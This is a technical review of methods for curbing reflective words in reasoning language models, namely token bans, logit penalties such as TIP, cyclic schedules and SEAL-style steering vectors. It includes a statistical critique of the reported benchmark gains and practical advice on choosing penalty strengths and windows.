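In the rerun, Qwen3-32B lost 9.1 points on AIME 2024 and 11.6 on AIME 2025, about as much as the distilled models. Song and colleagues averaged their baselines over 32 runs, but every AIME score they report for the ban is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests a single run on 30 problems. Any one of these scores could therefore be well off. Together they are stronger evidence of a loss, because all twelve (six models on two competitions) are below the baseline, by an average of 9.3 points. By chance alone, all twelve would fall below it about once in 4,000 times. A difference in settings between the baseline and ban runs could also shift all twelve scores in the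 same direction, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

The two teams' results agree on GPQA-Diamond, which has far more questions than AIME. Song and colleagues measured a drop from 65.2% to 60.1% for Qwen3-32B on this benchmark, close to the six-point drop in the original test. So the ban does lower the accuracy of this model, which both teams count as trained by reinforcement learning. Problem difficulty seems to predict the loss better than training method does.

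On easier problems, the rerun supports NoWait. Across the six models, accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 changed by between −2.6 and +1.1 points. Five models used 18–40% fewer thinking tokens on these two sets, and the sixth, Phi-4-reasoning, used 18% fewer on one and 2% fewer on the other. This is what one would expect if most reflection on easy problems comes after the answer, as Kang and colleagues found, and more of it comes before the answer on hard problems.

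Harder problems also give a ban more chances to interfere. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote an average of 13,767 tokens per problem on AIME 2025 in the original NoWait test. At the rate that Kou and colleagues measured for this model on the same competition, a response of that length would contain about 80 instances of "wait". The ban pushes the model onto a different path at each one, and the other 16 words on the list add more of these points.

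The saving may disappear outside mathematics. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, two of the six models wrote more with the ban and were slightly less accurate. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote 15% more and Qwen3-32B wrote 9% more. On tests of choosing and calling software tools, Song and colleagues report average savings of only 5–11% for five of the models, with accuracy changes between −2.4 and +1.0 points.

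### Words that span several tokens, and a control

Substring matching and exact matching both check one token at a time, so they miss words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. In a May 2026 study, Yu and colleagues handle this by converting each word into its token sequence and banning the sequence. Whenever the latest tokens match all but the last token of a banned sequence, they set the logit of that last token to minus infinity.

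If the vocabulary splits "Alternatively" into "Altern", "ative" and "ly", the ban forbids "ly" only after the model has written the first two pieces. This design keeps the pieces available for other words, but it also lets the model begin the banned word. The natural continuation is then "Alternative approach:", which serves the same purpose as "Alternatively".

Their list has 31 different words, only six of which are also on NoWait's: "wait", "alternatively", "hmm", "oh", "maybe" and "again". It leaves out "but" and "however" and includes "I", "we", "let", "consider", "assume" and "using". Banning these words prevents a mathematics model from writing ordinary steps such as "Let x be the number of apples" or "we get", as well as re-checks.

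Yu and colleagues therefore needed to know how much of any effect comes from losing reflective words and how much from losing thirty-odd words of any kind. They ran two controls on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling. One banned randomly chosen words such as "near", "large" and "first". The other banned words that were about as frequent in the model's output as the reflective ones. Accuracy for a single sampled answer, in percent:

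| Banned words | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, GSM8K | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 91.2 | 15.1 | 78.6 |
| Reflective | 23.4 | 89.5 | 10.1 | 75.6 |
| Random | 20.1 | 88.8 | 7.3 | 74.6 |
| Frequency-matched | 20.5 | 88.4 | 10.0 | 74.4 |

They conclude that reflective words have a specific function, since banning them has a different effect from banning other words. But the table fits at least as well with the more modest reading that banning common words hurts performance, and that banning reflective words hurts it, if anything, less than banning most others. The 1.5B model fell by 5.0 points on AIME 2024 when reflective words were banned and by 5.1 when equally frequent ordinary words were banned, so its loss may have nothing to do with reflection. NoWait had no such control, and some of the smaller Qwen3 models' losses may also come from banning "any", "other",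 "now" and "but", which have ordinary uses too.

### A distilled model that improved

The table shows conflicting results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model's score fell from 34.7% to 26.7% in the NoWait tests but rose from 21.6% to 23.4% in the tests by Yu and colleagues. In Yu's tests, the gain was larger for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct, which rose from 48.1% to 58.8%, or about three more problems.

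The most likely reason is the limit on response length. Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, an eighth of the limit in the NoWait tests. In the NoWait tests, this model used an average of 7,755 tokens per problem on AIME 2024 without the ban and 7,247 with it. Many responses must therefore have hit the lower limit before reaching an answer. That would also help explain why the unmodified model scored 21.6% in Yu and colleagues' tests but 49.5% in those by Song and colleagues. The 1.5B model probably also gave many responses with no usable answer on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten options per question, because it scored 7.7%, which is worse than guessing.

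Under a tight limit, accuracy is the share of responses that finish in time multiplied by the share of those that are correct. As an invented example, suppose that without a ban 30% of responses finish and 72% of these are correct, which gives an accuracy of 21.6%. If a ban makes responses shorter but the reasoning worse, so that 36% finish and 65% of these are correct, accuracy rises to 23.4%. The measured gain is therefore compatible with worse reasoning. Pass@16 benefits in the same way, because a problem counts as solved if just one of 16 attempts finishes in time with the right answer.

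GSM8K offers a check, because its grade-school problems are short enough that few responses should reach 4,096 tokens. The two groups' results are close on this benchmark, with the 7B model losing 1.7 points in the tests by Yu and colleagues and 2.1 in those by Song and colleagues.

The 4,096-token limit can't be the whole explanation. The 1.5B model had the same limit and should have gained from shorter responses too, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by a third, from 15.1% to 10.1%. Its pass@16 hardly changed, going from 35.3% to 36.3%. The word lists also differ, and a model that can't use "wait" but can still use "but" and "however" has easy ways to start a correction. The 7B result is relevant to anyone who has to stop a model at 4,096 tokens, but it isn't evidence that distilled models reason well without these words.

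Running both lists on the same models with a generous limit would settle most of this. Kou and colleagues state in an appendix to *Inherited, Not Invented* that they re-ran NoWait's 17-word ban and the longer list by Yu and colleagues on their own checkpoints, but they report neither accuracy nor length for either. They note that the published results conflict, since suppressing such words harmed accuracy in a 2025 study by Qian and colleagues but did little harm in NoWait. They conclude that deleting a word can't by itself establish what the word does.

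### What models write instead

Banning reflective words removes all of the words but only some of the reflection. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini sort responses by whether the model re-examined its work during the reasoning, after reaching an answer, or not at all. For the 7B model on GSM8K, almost all the responses that contained reflection before the ban still contained it afterwards. In one trace with no banned words, the model computes 170 apples, writes "There must be a mistake in my understanding", rereads the problem, and corrects the answer to 350 by including the sister's apples, which it had left out.

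They also tried a prompt that told the model to use formal language and avoid the listed words. This moved many of the same model's GSM8K responses into the group without reflection, which the ban had failed to do, but it was much less effective than the ban at removing the words. On MMLU-Pro, the instruction to avoid "wait" sometimes made "wait" more frequent.

The sorting puts a response with one re-check in the same group as a response with ten, so reflection can persist in nearly every response while its total amount falls. This is probably what happens, since otherwise the ban would save no tokens. Wang, Feng and colleagues print two Qwen3-32B traces that fit this explanation, for a problem that gives two equations in positive numbers and asks for x + y. Without the ban, the model works through essentially the same algebra five times. With it, the model discards an impossible root, checks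 the solution once against both equations, and stops. As its designers hoped, the ban cut the repetition and kept a check that could have caught an error.

The words a model can still use in place of the banned ones depend on the list and the model. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, for example, writes "but" and "perhaps" rather than "wait". NoWait's list would ban "but" and leave "perhaps", and the list by Yu and colleagues would do the reverse. The words to ban should therefore come from the traces of the model in question, but Wang, Feng and colleagues used the same words for every model and adapted only the spellings.

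Extending the ban to every substitute that turns up, such as "perhaps", "actually", "let me", "rereading", and the Chinese for "another", could lower accuracy because most of these also have ordinary uses. In the control experiment, banning thirty-odd ordinary words lowered the 7B model's GSM8K score by 2.4 to 2.8 points, more than banning its reflective words did.

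## Setting the strength and window of a logit penalty

Unlike a ban, a moderate logit penalty still lets the model write "wait" where it strongly favours the word, but it requires choosing a strength (α) and a window. The arithmetic of α is simple, but finding good values by experiment is harder because most published comparisons are too small to distinguish between settings.

### What a penalty of a given size does

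A penalty of α divides the odds of the listed words by exp(α). If their combined probability at some position is p before the penalty and p′ after it, then

p′ / (1 − p′) = exp(−α) · p / (1 − p),

which gives

p′ = p·exp(−α) / (p·exp(−α) + 1 − p).

How far the probability falls depends on its starting value. The table below applies the formula to three measured probabilities of "wait". Ding and colleagues measured 88% where their model had written the word. Hwang and colleagues measured 15.4% after a paragraph break and 2.15% after a full stop.

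| Before | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 73% | 27% | 4.7% | 0.03% |
| 15.4% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| 2.15% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.01% | below 0.001% |

A penalty of α = 10 cuts a word's probability from 88% to about 0.03%, so any penalty of this size or more effectively bans the word.

Applying the formula to an average probability exaggerates the penalty's effect. Suppose a response has 100 paragraph breaks and the average probability of "wait" after them is about 15%. If every break had that probability, a penalty of 3 would reduce the expected number of "waits" from 15 to about one. But if the probability is 90% at 17 breaks and zero at the other 83, the same penalty leaves about five.

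The effect of a penalty also depends on the sampling settings. Most people run reasoning models at a temperature T of 0.6 or 0.7, and the software divides every logit by T before the softmax. If it subtracts the penalty α before dividing, the penalized word's odds shrink by a factor of exp(α/T) instead of exp(α), so a penalty of 3 at temperature 0.6 is as strong as a penalty of 5 at temperature 1. Many setups also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach, say, 95% probability. At some positions, a moderate penalty can push "wait" into the last 5%, which removes it completely.

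### The thought-switching penalty

The logit penalty that Wang and colleagues proposed in January 2025 to reduce underthinking is called the thought-switching penalty, or TIP. Their list therefore consists of words that announce a new approach, such as "alternatively". The full rule is

z′(v) = z(v) − α if v is on the list and t < Ψ + β, and z′(v) = z(v) otherwise,

where t is the current position and Ψ is the position at which the current thought began. Suppose β is 600 and the model starts a new approach at token 1,000. The penalty then applies up to token 1,599, after which the model can switch freely. If it switches anyway at token 1,200, the window restarts there and runs to token 1,799.

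The formula doesn't specify how to recognize a new thought while the model is running. For their analysis, Wang and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to divide finished responses into thoughts, which would be far too slow during generation. The obvious substitute is to treat each switching word as the start of a new thought, though this misses changes of approach that the model makes without using a switching word. Wang and colleagues released their code with the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper.

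They chose α and β on the 60 problems of AIME 2022 and 2023, using QwQ-32B-Preview and sampling 32 responses per problem. Accuracy in percent:

| | β = 300 | β = 400 | β = 500 | β = 600 | β = 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 3 | 35.2 | 39.3 | 38.5 | 39.8 | 37.1 |
| α = 5 | 37.0 | 37.1 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| α = 10 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 39.1 | 38.0 | 39.0 |
| α = 20 | 39.4 | 38.4 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 38.3 |

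As the window β grows from 300 to 600, accuracy rises from 35.2% to 39.8% at a penalty strength of α = 3 but falls from 39.4% to 38.0% at α = 20. The researchers concluded that a longer window helps when the penalty is mild and hurts when it is strong. They chose α = 3 and β = 600, which gave the highest accuracy in the grid.

Most of these differences are probably noise. Each cell averages 60 × 32 = 1,920 responses. If each response had an independent 38% chance of being right, a cell would have a standard error of √(0.38 × 0.62 / 1,920), or 1.1 percentage points, and the difference between two cells would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The true errors are somewhat smaller, because the model solves some problems nearly always and others almost never. The 20 cells have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so they differ about as much as 20 repeats of a single setting would.

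The drop at α = 20 is smaller than one standard error. The drop from 39.8% to 37.1% at α = 3, when β goes from 600 to 700, is probably noise as well, since it is hard to see why another 100 tokens would undo most of the gain from the previous 300. Only the 35.2% stands out, and it comes from the mildest combination in the grid, where a smaller effect is plausible. The best of 20 equally good settings would reach about 40% by luck, so the top score of 39.8% is no evidence that α = 3 and β = 600 are better than their neighbours.

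The penalty's strength barely affected accuracy in the grid. Averaged over the five windows, accuracy was 38.0% at α = 3, which divides a switching word's odds by 20 (before temperature), and 38.7% at α = 20, which divides them by nearly 500 million. Blocking the switching words completely for a few hundred tokens at a time therefore worked as well as discouraging them. The grid has no cell for the unmodified model, so it doesn't show whether either helped.

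### Did fewer switches bring better answers?

Wang and colleagues then used α = 3 and β = 600 on problems they had not tuned on, again with 32 samples each:

| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | Switching words per response |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH-500 problems | 83.1 → 83.7 | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA-Diamond | 57.6 → 59.1 | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3 → 44.1 | 16.1 → 13.9 |
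| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4 → 64.1 | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8 → 74.8 | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in all five tests. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the standard error of a difference is about 2 points, so only QwQ's gain of 5.8 points is clearly larger than noise.

But the largest falls in switching did not come with the largest gains in accuracy, as they should have if fewer switches led to better answers. QwQ's accuracy rose most on AIME 2024, where its switching words fell by only 14%. On GPQA-Diamond, they fell by two thirds and accuracy rose by 1.5 points. DeepSeek-R1 lost more than half of its switching words and gained one point.

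The paper's underthinking score raises the same doubt. For a wrong response, the score is the share of tokens that come after the first thought that could have led to the right answer. Wang and colleagues average it over all responses, counting right ones as zero, so the average falls automatically when a model gets more answers right. For QwQ on AIME 2024, it fell from 40.6% to 35.8% with the penalty. Dividing by the share of wrong responses gives the average for wrong responses alone, which barely changed, from 66% without the penalty to 64% with it. TIP may well raise accuracy a little, but the evidence that it does so by reducing underthinking is weak.

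TIP worked better than a prompt. When Wang and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway, its switching words fell only from 13.8 to 12.0 and its accuracy dropped to 72.4%. TIP also improved majority voting on AIME 2024, where taking the most common answer among four QwQ samples gave 43.7% accuracy without the penalty and 51.4% with it.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gain in *SmartSwitch*. When they applied TIP to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 31.3%, about one standard error. They object that TIP discourages switching whether or not the current approach could still lead to a solution. The objection is fair, since Li and colleagues found that half of the steps flagged by reflective words left a branch that could no longer lead to one.

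In the paper's own method, a second model rates each abandoned thought, and if the rating exceeds a threshold, the software goes back and tells the reasoning model to continue with that thought. The paper reports a score of 40.0% with this method, but only at a threshold of 0.70. The same model scored 30.0% at 0.69 and 0.71, so most of the gain is probably luck.

### A constant penalty to save tokens

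Wang and colleagues report no response lengths for TIP. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, by Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), provides better evidence on saving tokens. They used no window, subtracting a constant from the logits of 50 tokens at every position. The list includes "wait", "but", "alternatively", "perhaps" and "maybe", but not "so", which can help a model reach its conclusion. They tried eight strengths from 0.5 to 4 on five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using mathematics, science and coding problems.

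At the best strength for each uncompressed model, thinking became 5.6–10.0% shorter and accuracy rose by 0.8 to 3.4 points. (The study is mainly about compressed models, which saved more.) The accuracy gains come mostly from picking the best of eight results. Accuracy varied between strengths with a standard deviation of 1.2 to 2.0 points, depending on the model, and the best of eight equally good settings scores, on average, about 1.4 standard deviations above their mean. That alone would produce an average gain of 2.4 points, and the measured gains average 2.2. A mild constant penalty therefore probably saves 6–10% of the tokens and barely changes accuracy.

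The constant penalty reduces length much less than NoWait does on some models, but it seems to do less harm. For QwQ-32B, it reduced length by 9.6% on average, and by about 20% on a set of AIME problems (from 15,300 tokens to 12,300).

The strength of the penalty mattered little here too. On compressed copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, every value from 0.5 to 4 shortened the thinking by at least 12% on average. A penalty of 0.5 reduces a word's odds by only 39%, or 57% at the temperature of 0.6 that Lotfi and colleagues used. Perhaps such a small change is enough because, as Ding and colleagues found, one "wait" makes others more likely.

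Raising the logits had a far larger effect than lowering them. When Lotfi and colleagues added 3 to the logits instead of subtracting 3, the same compressed copies wrote almost five times as much and lost 31 points of accuracy.

### A cyclic schedule

Even so, one method raises the logits half of the time. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CyclicReflex*, argue that a model can reflect too little as well as too much, and that a fixed penalty corrects only the second fault. They add a triangular wave to the logits of the reflective words:

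z′(v) = z(v) + δ(t), with δ(t) = A · |4 · ((t − C/4) mod C) / C − 2| − A.

Here A is the amplitude, C is the period in tokens, and "mod" gives the remainder after division. With A = 5 and C = 600, the adjustment rises from zero to +5 at token 150, where it multiplies the odds of "wait" by 148. It then falls through zero at token 300 to −5 at token 450, where it divides the odds by 148. It returns to zero at token 600, and the cycle repeats.

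The idea comes from neural network training, where some schedules alternate between large steps, which explore, and small steps, which settle on a solution. Promoting reflective words corresponds to the large steps and suppressing them to the small ones, though only by analogy. The wave depends only on the token count, so it may promote "wait" just after the model has finished a correct solution or suppress it just after a mistake.

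Fan and colleagues compared several schedules on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Accuracy in percent:

| Adjustment to reflective words | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 43 | 31 | 81 |
| Fixed penalty (TIP) | 87 | 43 | 30 | 85 |
| Fixed boost | 85 | 40 | 33 | 83 |
| Random noise | 82 | 41 | 30 | 79 |
| Boost that fades into a penalty | 87 | 45 | 33 | 87 |
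| Cyclic | 89 | 50 | 37 | 90 |

The cyclic schedule also had the highest accuracy on two other distilled models and three Qwen3 models. However, Fan and colleagues ran the tests in a way that favours the method.

They searched for the best amplitude and period on each benchmark, trying amplitudes from 1 to 10, and don't mention using a separate set of problems for the search. The 7-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to two more problems solved out of 30. For the distilled models, every cyclic score on AIME is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests a single run per setting. Trying a dozen settings once each on 30 problems will usually turn up one that solves two more by chance. They also searched for TIP's best settings, so the comparison with TIP is fairer in this respect than the comparison with the unmodified model.

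The test is less fair in another way, because Fan and colleagues seem to have used a weaker method than the one Wang and colleagues proposed. In their formula for TIP, the penalty applies only up to a fixed token in the response and doesn't restart with each new thought. Their plot fits this, showing that TIP reduces reflective words mainly in the first thousand tokens.

They also stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, and many AIME problems need more. Under this limit, the unmodified Qwen3-4B solved 3% of AIME 2025, compared with 59.6% in Song and colleagues' tests. As with bans, some of the gain may come from more responses finishing within the limit rather than from better reasoning.

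CyclicReflex doesn't shorten the thinking much. Across three distilled models and four mathematics benchmarks, responses were between 7% shorter and 1% longer, counted in words. It is surprising that they didn't get much longer, since a constant boost lengthened responses in the tests by Lotfi and colleagues, and the peak of a wave with A = 5 raises a 15.4% probability of "wait" to 96%. Perhaps the suppressing half of each cycle interrupts any run of re-checks before it gets long. The length limit also hides part of any increase.

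Fan and colleagues report that the period matters more than the amplitude. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a period of 600 added the most correct answers at each of the amplitudes 4, 5 and 6, and the wave worked best when it began by promoting reflection. TIP's β is also 600, probably by coincidence. On AIME, they searched only periods from 1,000 to 2,000.

The second-best schedule in the table may be more useful than the best one. It promotes reflective words at the start and gradually shifts to penalizing them, which fits the evidence that rethinking before the first answer is sometimes useful but re-checking afterward rarely is. The schedule's gains of 1 to 6 points are too small to be sure of, but the reason for using it is based on that evidence rather than on an analogy.

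### Hard and easy problems

Fan and colleagues argue against a fixed penalty mainly because TIP raised accuracy on hard problems but lowered it on easy and medium ones. They sorted the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to MATH-500 into easy, medium and hard groups by length and number of reflective words. Without TIP, the model got 92% of the easy group, 71% of the medium group and 21% of the hard group right. On one medium problem, about seating people in a circle, the model wrote 32 reflective words and answered correctly without TIP, but wrote 11 and answered incorrectly with it.

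The sorting could produce this pattern by itself. Some answers landed in the hard group because the model happened to wander on that run, and some landed in the easy group because it got lucky. Rerunning the unmodified model would tend to give better results on the first group and worse results on the second. Comparing two unmodified runs would show how much of the pattern this explains, but Fan and colleagues don't report such a comparison. CyclicReflex improved all three groups, though with settings chosen on the same benchmark. The pattern is also the opposite of the one in tests of NoWait, where the model did about as well on easy problems but worse on hard ones.

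Another way to treat hard and easy stretches differently is to vary the penalty's strength with how well the reasoning is going. In *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a small separate model to estimate, after each step, the chance that the current path will reach a correct answer. If the estimate is 0.4 or lower, there is no penalty on reflective words, so the reasoning model can reconsider freely. The full penalty applies at 0.8 or higher, and half the penalty applies in between.

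The penalty, combined with early stopping and trimming the model's stored context, saved 37–65% of the tokens on three models and lowered average accuracy by 1.9 to 2.7 points. When Zhu and colleagues used the penalty alone on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model lost accuracy on the harder problems, so the other two techniques may account for most of the combined result.

### Choosing starting values

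Since no experiment has identified a best strength, it makes sense to start from the probabilities of the model in question. If a reflective word has probability p at a typical place where the model uses it, and the aim is to reduce this to q, the odds formula gives

α = T · [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))],

where T is the temperature and p and q are probabilities at that temperature. Going from 15% to 1% takes a penalty of 2.9 at temperature 1 and 1.7 at temperature 0.6. Values between 1 and 3 are a reasonable first try for most models. A value of 5 or more is worth trying only if the word count has barely moved.

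The right window depends on the purpose of the penalty. To make a model persist with an approach, the penalty should apply to switching words such as "alternatively", and β should be about as long as the usual gap between them. In Wang and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, this gap averaged 460 tokens for QwQ-32B-Preview, 580 for DeepSeek-R1 and 820 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so a β of 600 is longer than the average gap for QwQ-32B-Preview but shorter than that for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

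To save tokens, the penalty should apply to words that start re-checks, such as "wait", and ideally only after the model has stated an answer. If detecting that moment is too much trouble, a mild constant penalty over the whole thinking phase is the simplest choice.

Three or four settings, always including α = 0, are enough for a first comparison. Length and word counts are better guides for tuning than accuracy because they change more. Detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy with reasonable confidence can take around 10,000 responses per setting, five times as many as Wang and colleagues had in each cell. Accuracy still matters most, so the chosen setting needs a separate test on problems that were not used to choose it.

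### When the penalty is too strong or lasts too long

Reading a few dozen traces will often show that a penalty is too strong before the accuracy figures do. One sign is that the listed words vanish but the thinking stays about as long, because the model re-checks its work in other words. Another is odd substitutes, like the Chinese and Spanish words in the NoWait trace. In the worst case, the thinking gets longer because the model keeps working on an approach it would otherwise have dropped. This may have happened to the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model in the tests by Fan and colleagues, which wrote 11% more on AIME 2025 with the fixed penalty. A rise in the share of responses that hit the length limit points to the same problem.

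Too long a window also keeps the model on failing approaches. Plotting the number of tokens from the start of each thought to the next switching word can help detect this. A spike just after β means that the penalty is delaying switches rather than preventing them. When Wang and colleagues applied TIP to DeepSeek-R1 with β = 600, the average gap between switching words grew from 580 to 942 tokens, which is consistent with many switches coming soon after the window closed. If these delayed switches are mostly away from approaches that were failing anyway, the extra tokens are wasted, and a shorter window is better.

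## Finding a direction for reflection in the activations

A steering vector for reflection is usually the average activation at places where the model reflects minus the average at places where it doesn't. Computing it takes a few lines of code, but choosing the places is harder, because the vector includes every average difference between the two sets of places, even differences unrelated to reflection.

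### How SEAL builds its vector

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, set out a procedure that several later methods build on or compare themselves with. (They are a different team from the Chen, Xu and colleagues who named overthinking.) It has five steps:

1. Let the model solve 1,000 training problems from MATH, a large collection of competition problems, and keep its reasoning traces.
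2. Split each trace at its blank lines. Each piece is a "thought".
3. Label each thought by keyword. A thought that opens with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another approach" is a transition. A thought that opens with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "verify", "hold on" or "let me check" is a reflection. Everything else is execution, the ordinary step-by-step work.
4. For each thought, record the activation at one chosen layer, at the paragraph break that opens the thought.
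5. Average the execution activations, average the reflection and transition activations together, and subtract:

S = mean(execution) − mean(reflection and transition).

S points away from reflection, so SEAL adds it to the activations. This differs only in sign from the earlier use of the vector d, which pointed towards reflection and needed a negative λ.

The paragraph break is a sensible place to look because the model has just finished one thought and is about to generate the first word of the next, so the activation there should contain whatever determines whether a re-check follows. Chen and colleagues plotted these activations for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model using t-SNE, which places similar points near each other on a flat map. At layer 20 of 28, execution thoughts barely overlapped with reflections and transitions, which lay closer to each other.

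Some of this separation comes from SEAL's method. SEAL counts a thought as a reflection if it opens with "Wait", and the model predicts that word from the activation just before it. The map could look much the same if the direction encoded only that the next word is "Wait".

The vector from MATH also shortens responses on other tasks. It cut the 1.5B model's responses from 2,015 tokens to 999 on GSM8K, and from 8,205 to 6,923 on a set of coding problems. Vectors built from those tasks' own traces shortened responses slightly less. The choice of direction also matters. When Chen and colleagues weakened execution instead of reflection in a 7B model, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.8% to 65.0%.

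SEAL's accuracy gains are less impressive than they look. It raised the 1.5B model's score on MATH-500 from 67.0% to 78.0%, but this was with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and easily gets small models stuck in loops. With ordinary sampling, the unmodified model already scored 79.9%, and SEAL added 1.7 points while cutting length by 26%.

### An example with two numbers

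Suppose an activation had only two numbers instead of thousands. The first is high when the model is about to re-check something, and the second grows as the trace gets longer. Six paragraph breaks give these values:

| Next thought | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Reflection or transition | (4, 3), (6, 2), (5, 4) | (5, 3) |

The steering vector is S = (2, 2) − (5, 3) = (−3, −1). If the activation at a new break is (5, 2), adding S gives (2, 1). This resembles the activation at a break before an ordinary step, so the model probably doesn't re-check.

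If the activation is (2, 2) at a break where the model was going to carry on anyway, adding S gives (−1, 1), which is unlike anything in the table. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) makes this objection to fixed vectors in general, arguing that a vector pushing only away from overthinking, with no target, can overshoot into underthinking.

The −1 in the second place is a different problem, because it comes from position in the trace, not reflection. Re-checks in this example come later on average, so the vector also pushes the activation towards "early in the trace". With two labelled numbers, one could set the second to zero, but the thousands of numbers in a real activation have no labels.

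### Which tokens to read

SEAL uses the activations at one token per thought, but other teams have used more tokens, or earlier ones. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the sentences in 500 reasoning traces by behaviour. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over the labelled stretch and the token just before it, up to 10 tokens, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. This gave separate vectors for backtracking and for expressing uncertainty. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector produced more of its behaviour and subtracting it produced less.

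Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, used a similar method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and varied how far before the backtracking they read the activations. The best window was about 13 to 8 tokens before it, usually at the start of the previous sentence. In the pen example, that is roughly where the model writes "The change is 50". The activations apparently contain something that leads to backtracking a sentence before it happens.

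They measured success by how many more times the model wrote "wait" or "hmm" when they added the vector. This is good evidence of whether adding the vector causes reflection, but weaker evidence of whether subtracting it prevents reflection. The best window for subtraction could also be different.

Ward and colleagues also ran the same traces through the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, which had no training on reasoning traces, and computed a vector from its activations. More surprisingly, this vector was about as effective at making the reasoning model backtrack as the reasoning model's own vector. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means parallel, 0 perpendicular). Neither made the base model backtrack. The base model seems to have had the representation already, and fine-tuning taught the model to respond to it by backtracking.

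They also checked whether the vector just directly raised the logit of "wait". Multiplying a vector by the matrix that turns final activations into logits gives its direct effect on the logits. The base model's vector from layer 10 did not directly raise the logits of "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at steering. So at least one effective vector represents something more abstract than the next word. This may not be true of SEAL's vector, which comes from a later layer, right before the word.

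Ward and colleagues also found the direction at many tokens where no backtracking followed, and some backtracking occurred without it. They suspect that it is one of several signals the model combines.

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for such signals without labelling any behaviour. They trained a crosscoder on the same distilled model and its base. A crosscoder is a small network that expresses the activations of two models as sums of a few features from a shared dictionary, which here contained 32,768 features. For each feature, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would fall if they set the feature to zero at the token just before the word. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

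The features that made "wait" more likely mostly appeared around backtracking. Amplifying them often produced "WaitWaitWait", and reversing them made the word disappear. The features that made "wait" less likely were more varied, with some appearing where the model was wrapping up and others where it was starting over from an earlier step or expressing uncertainty.

Troitskii and colleagues amplified three of the features that make "wait" less likely, one at a time, during the first 100 tokens of 100 MATH-500 problems. Accuracy stayed close to its original 81%, but the responses got longer by a median of 21% to 39%. A model that starts over is re-examining its work even if it never writes "wait". Counting the word is therefore a poor way to choose a vector for saving tokens, and counting the tokens themselves is better.

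### Which labels to trust

Keywords are the easiest labels to produce, but they are noisy. Ward and colleagues compared the keyword "wait" with GPT-4o's labels for backtracking. GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences flagged by the keyword as backtracking, and the keyword flagged 65% of all the sentences GPT-4o labelled that way. When the researchers judged the flagged sentences themselves, they accepted about 83% as backtracking, so some of the disagreement came from errors in GPT-4o's labels.

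Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, identify a more basic problem with using keywords to label reflection. The model computes the activation at a paragraph break before the next token is sampled, so the activation can encode how likely a re-check is but not whether sampling will produce one. If a re-check had a 10% chance and happened, keyword matching labels the break as reflection, even though the model would probably have done something else.

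They model the activation at a place b as

h(b) = z(b)·δ + μ(b) + ε(b),

where δ is the reflection direction they want, z(b) is 1 if the model is committed to reflecting and 0 otherwise, μ(b) depends on the problem and the state of the reasoning, and ε(b) is noise. If z(b) is 1 with probability p(b), and the μ terms cancel between the two groups, the difference of averages comes out at about p̄·δ, where p̄ is the average of p(b) over the labelled places. A low p̄ leaves a weak signal among the same amount of noise.

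To estimate p(b), they used keywords to find 541 places in 100 traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, cut the trace at each place, and let the model continue 10 times. The behaviour never came back at 292 of the places. It came back in at least 8 of the 10 continuations at only 36, so they call the other 93.3% unstable. The average p̄ was 0.167. They built the vector from only the 36 stable places, where p̄ was about 0.9.

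They calculate that this makes the signal 5.4 times as strong. But averaging over 36 activations instead of 541 also increases the noise by a factor of about √15, or 3.9, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of only about 1.4.

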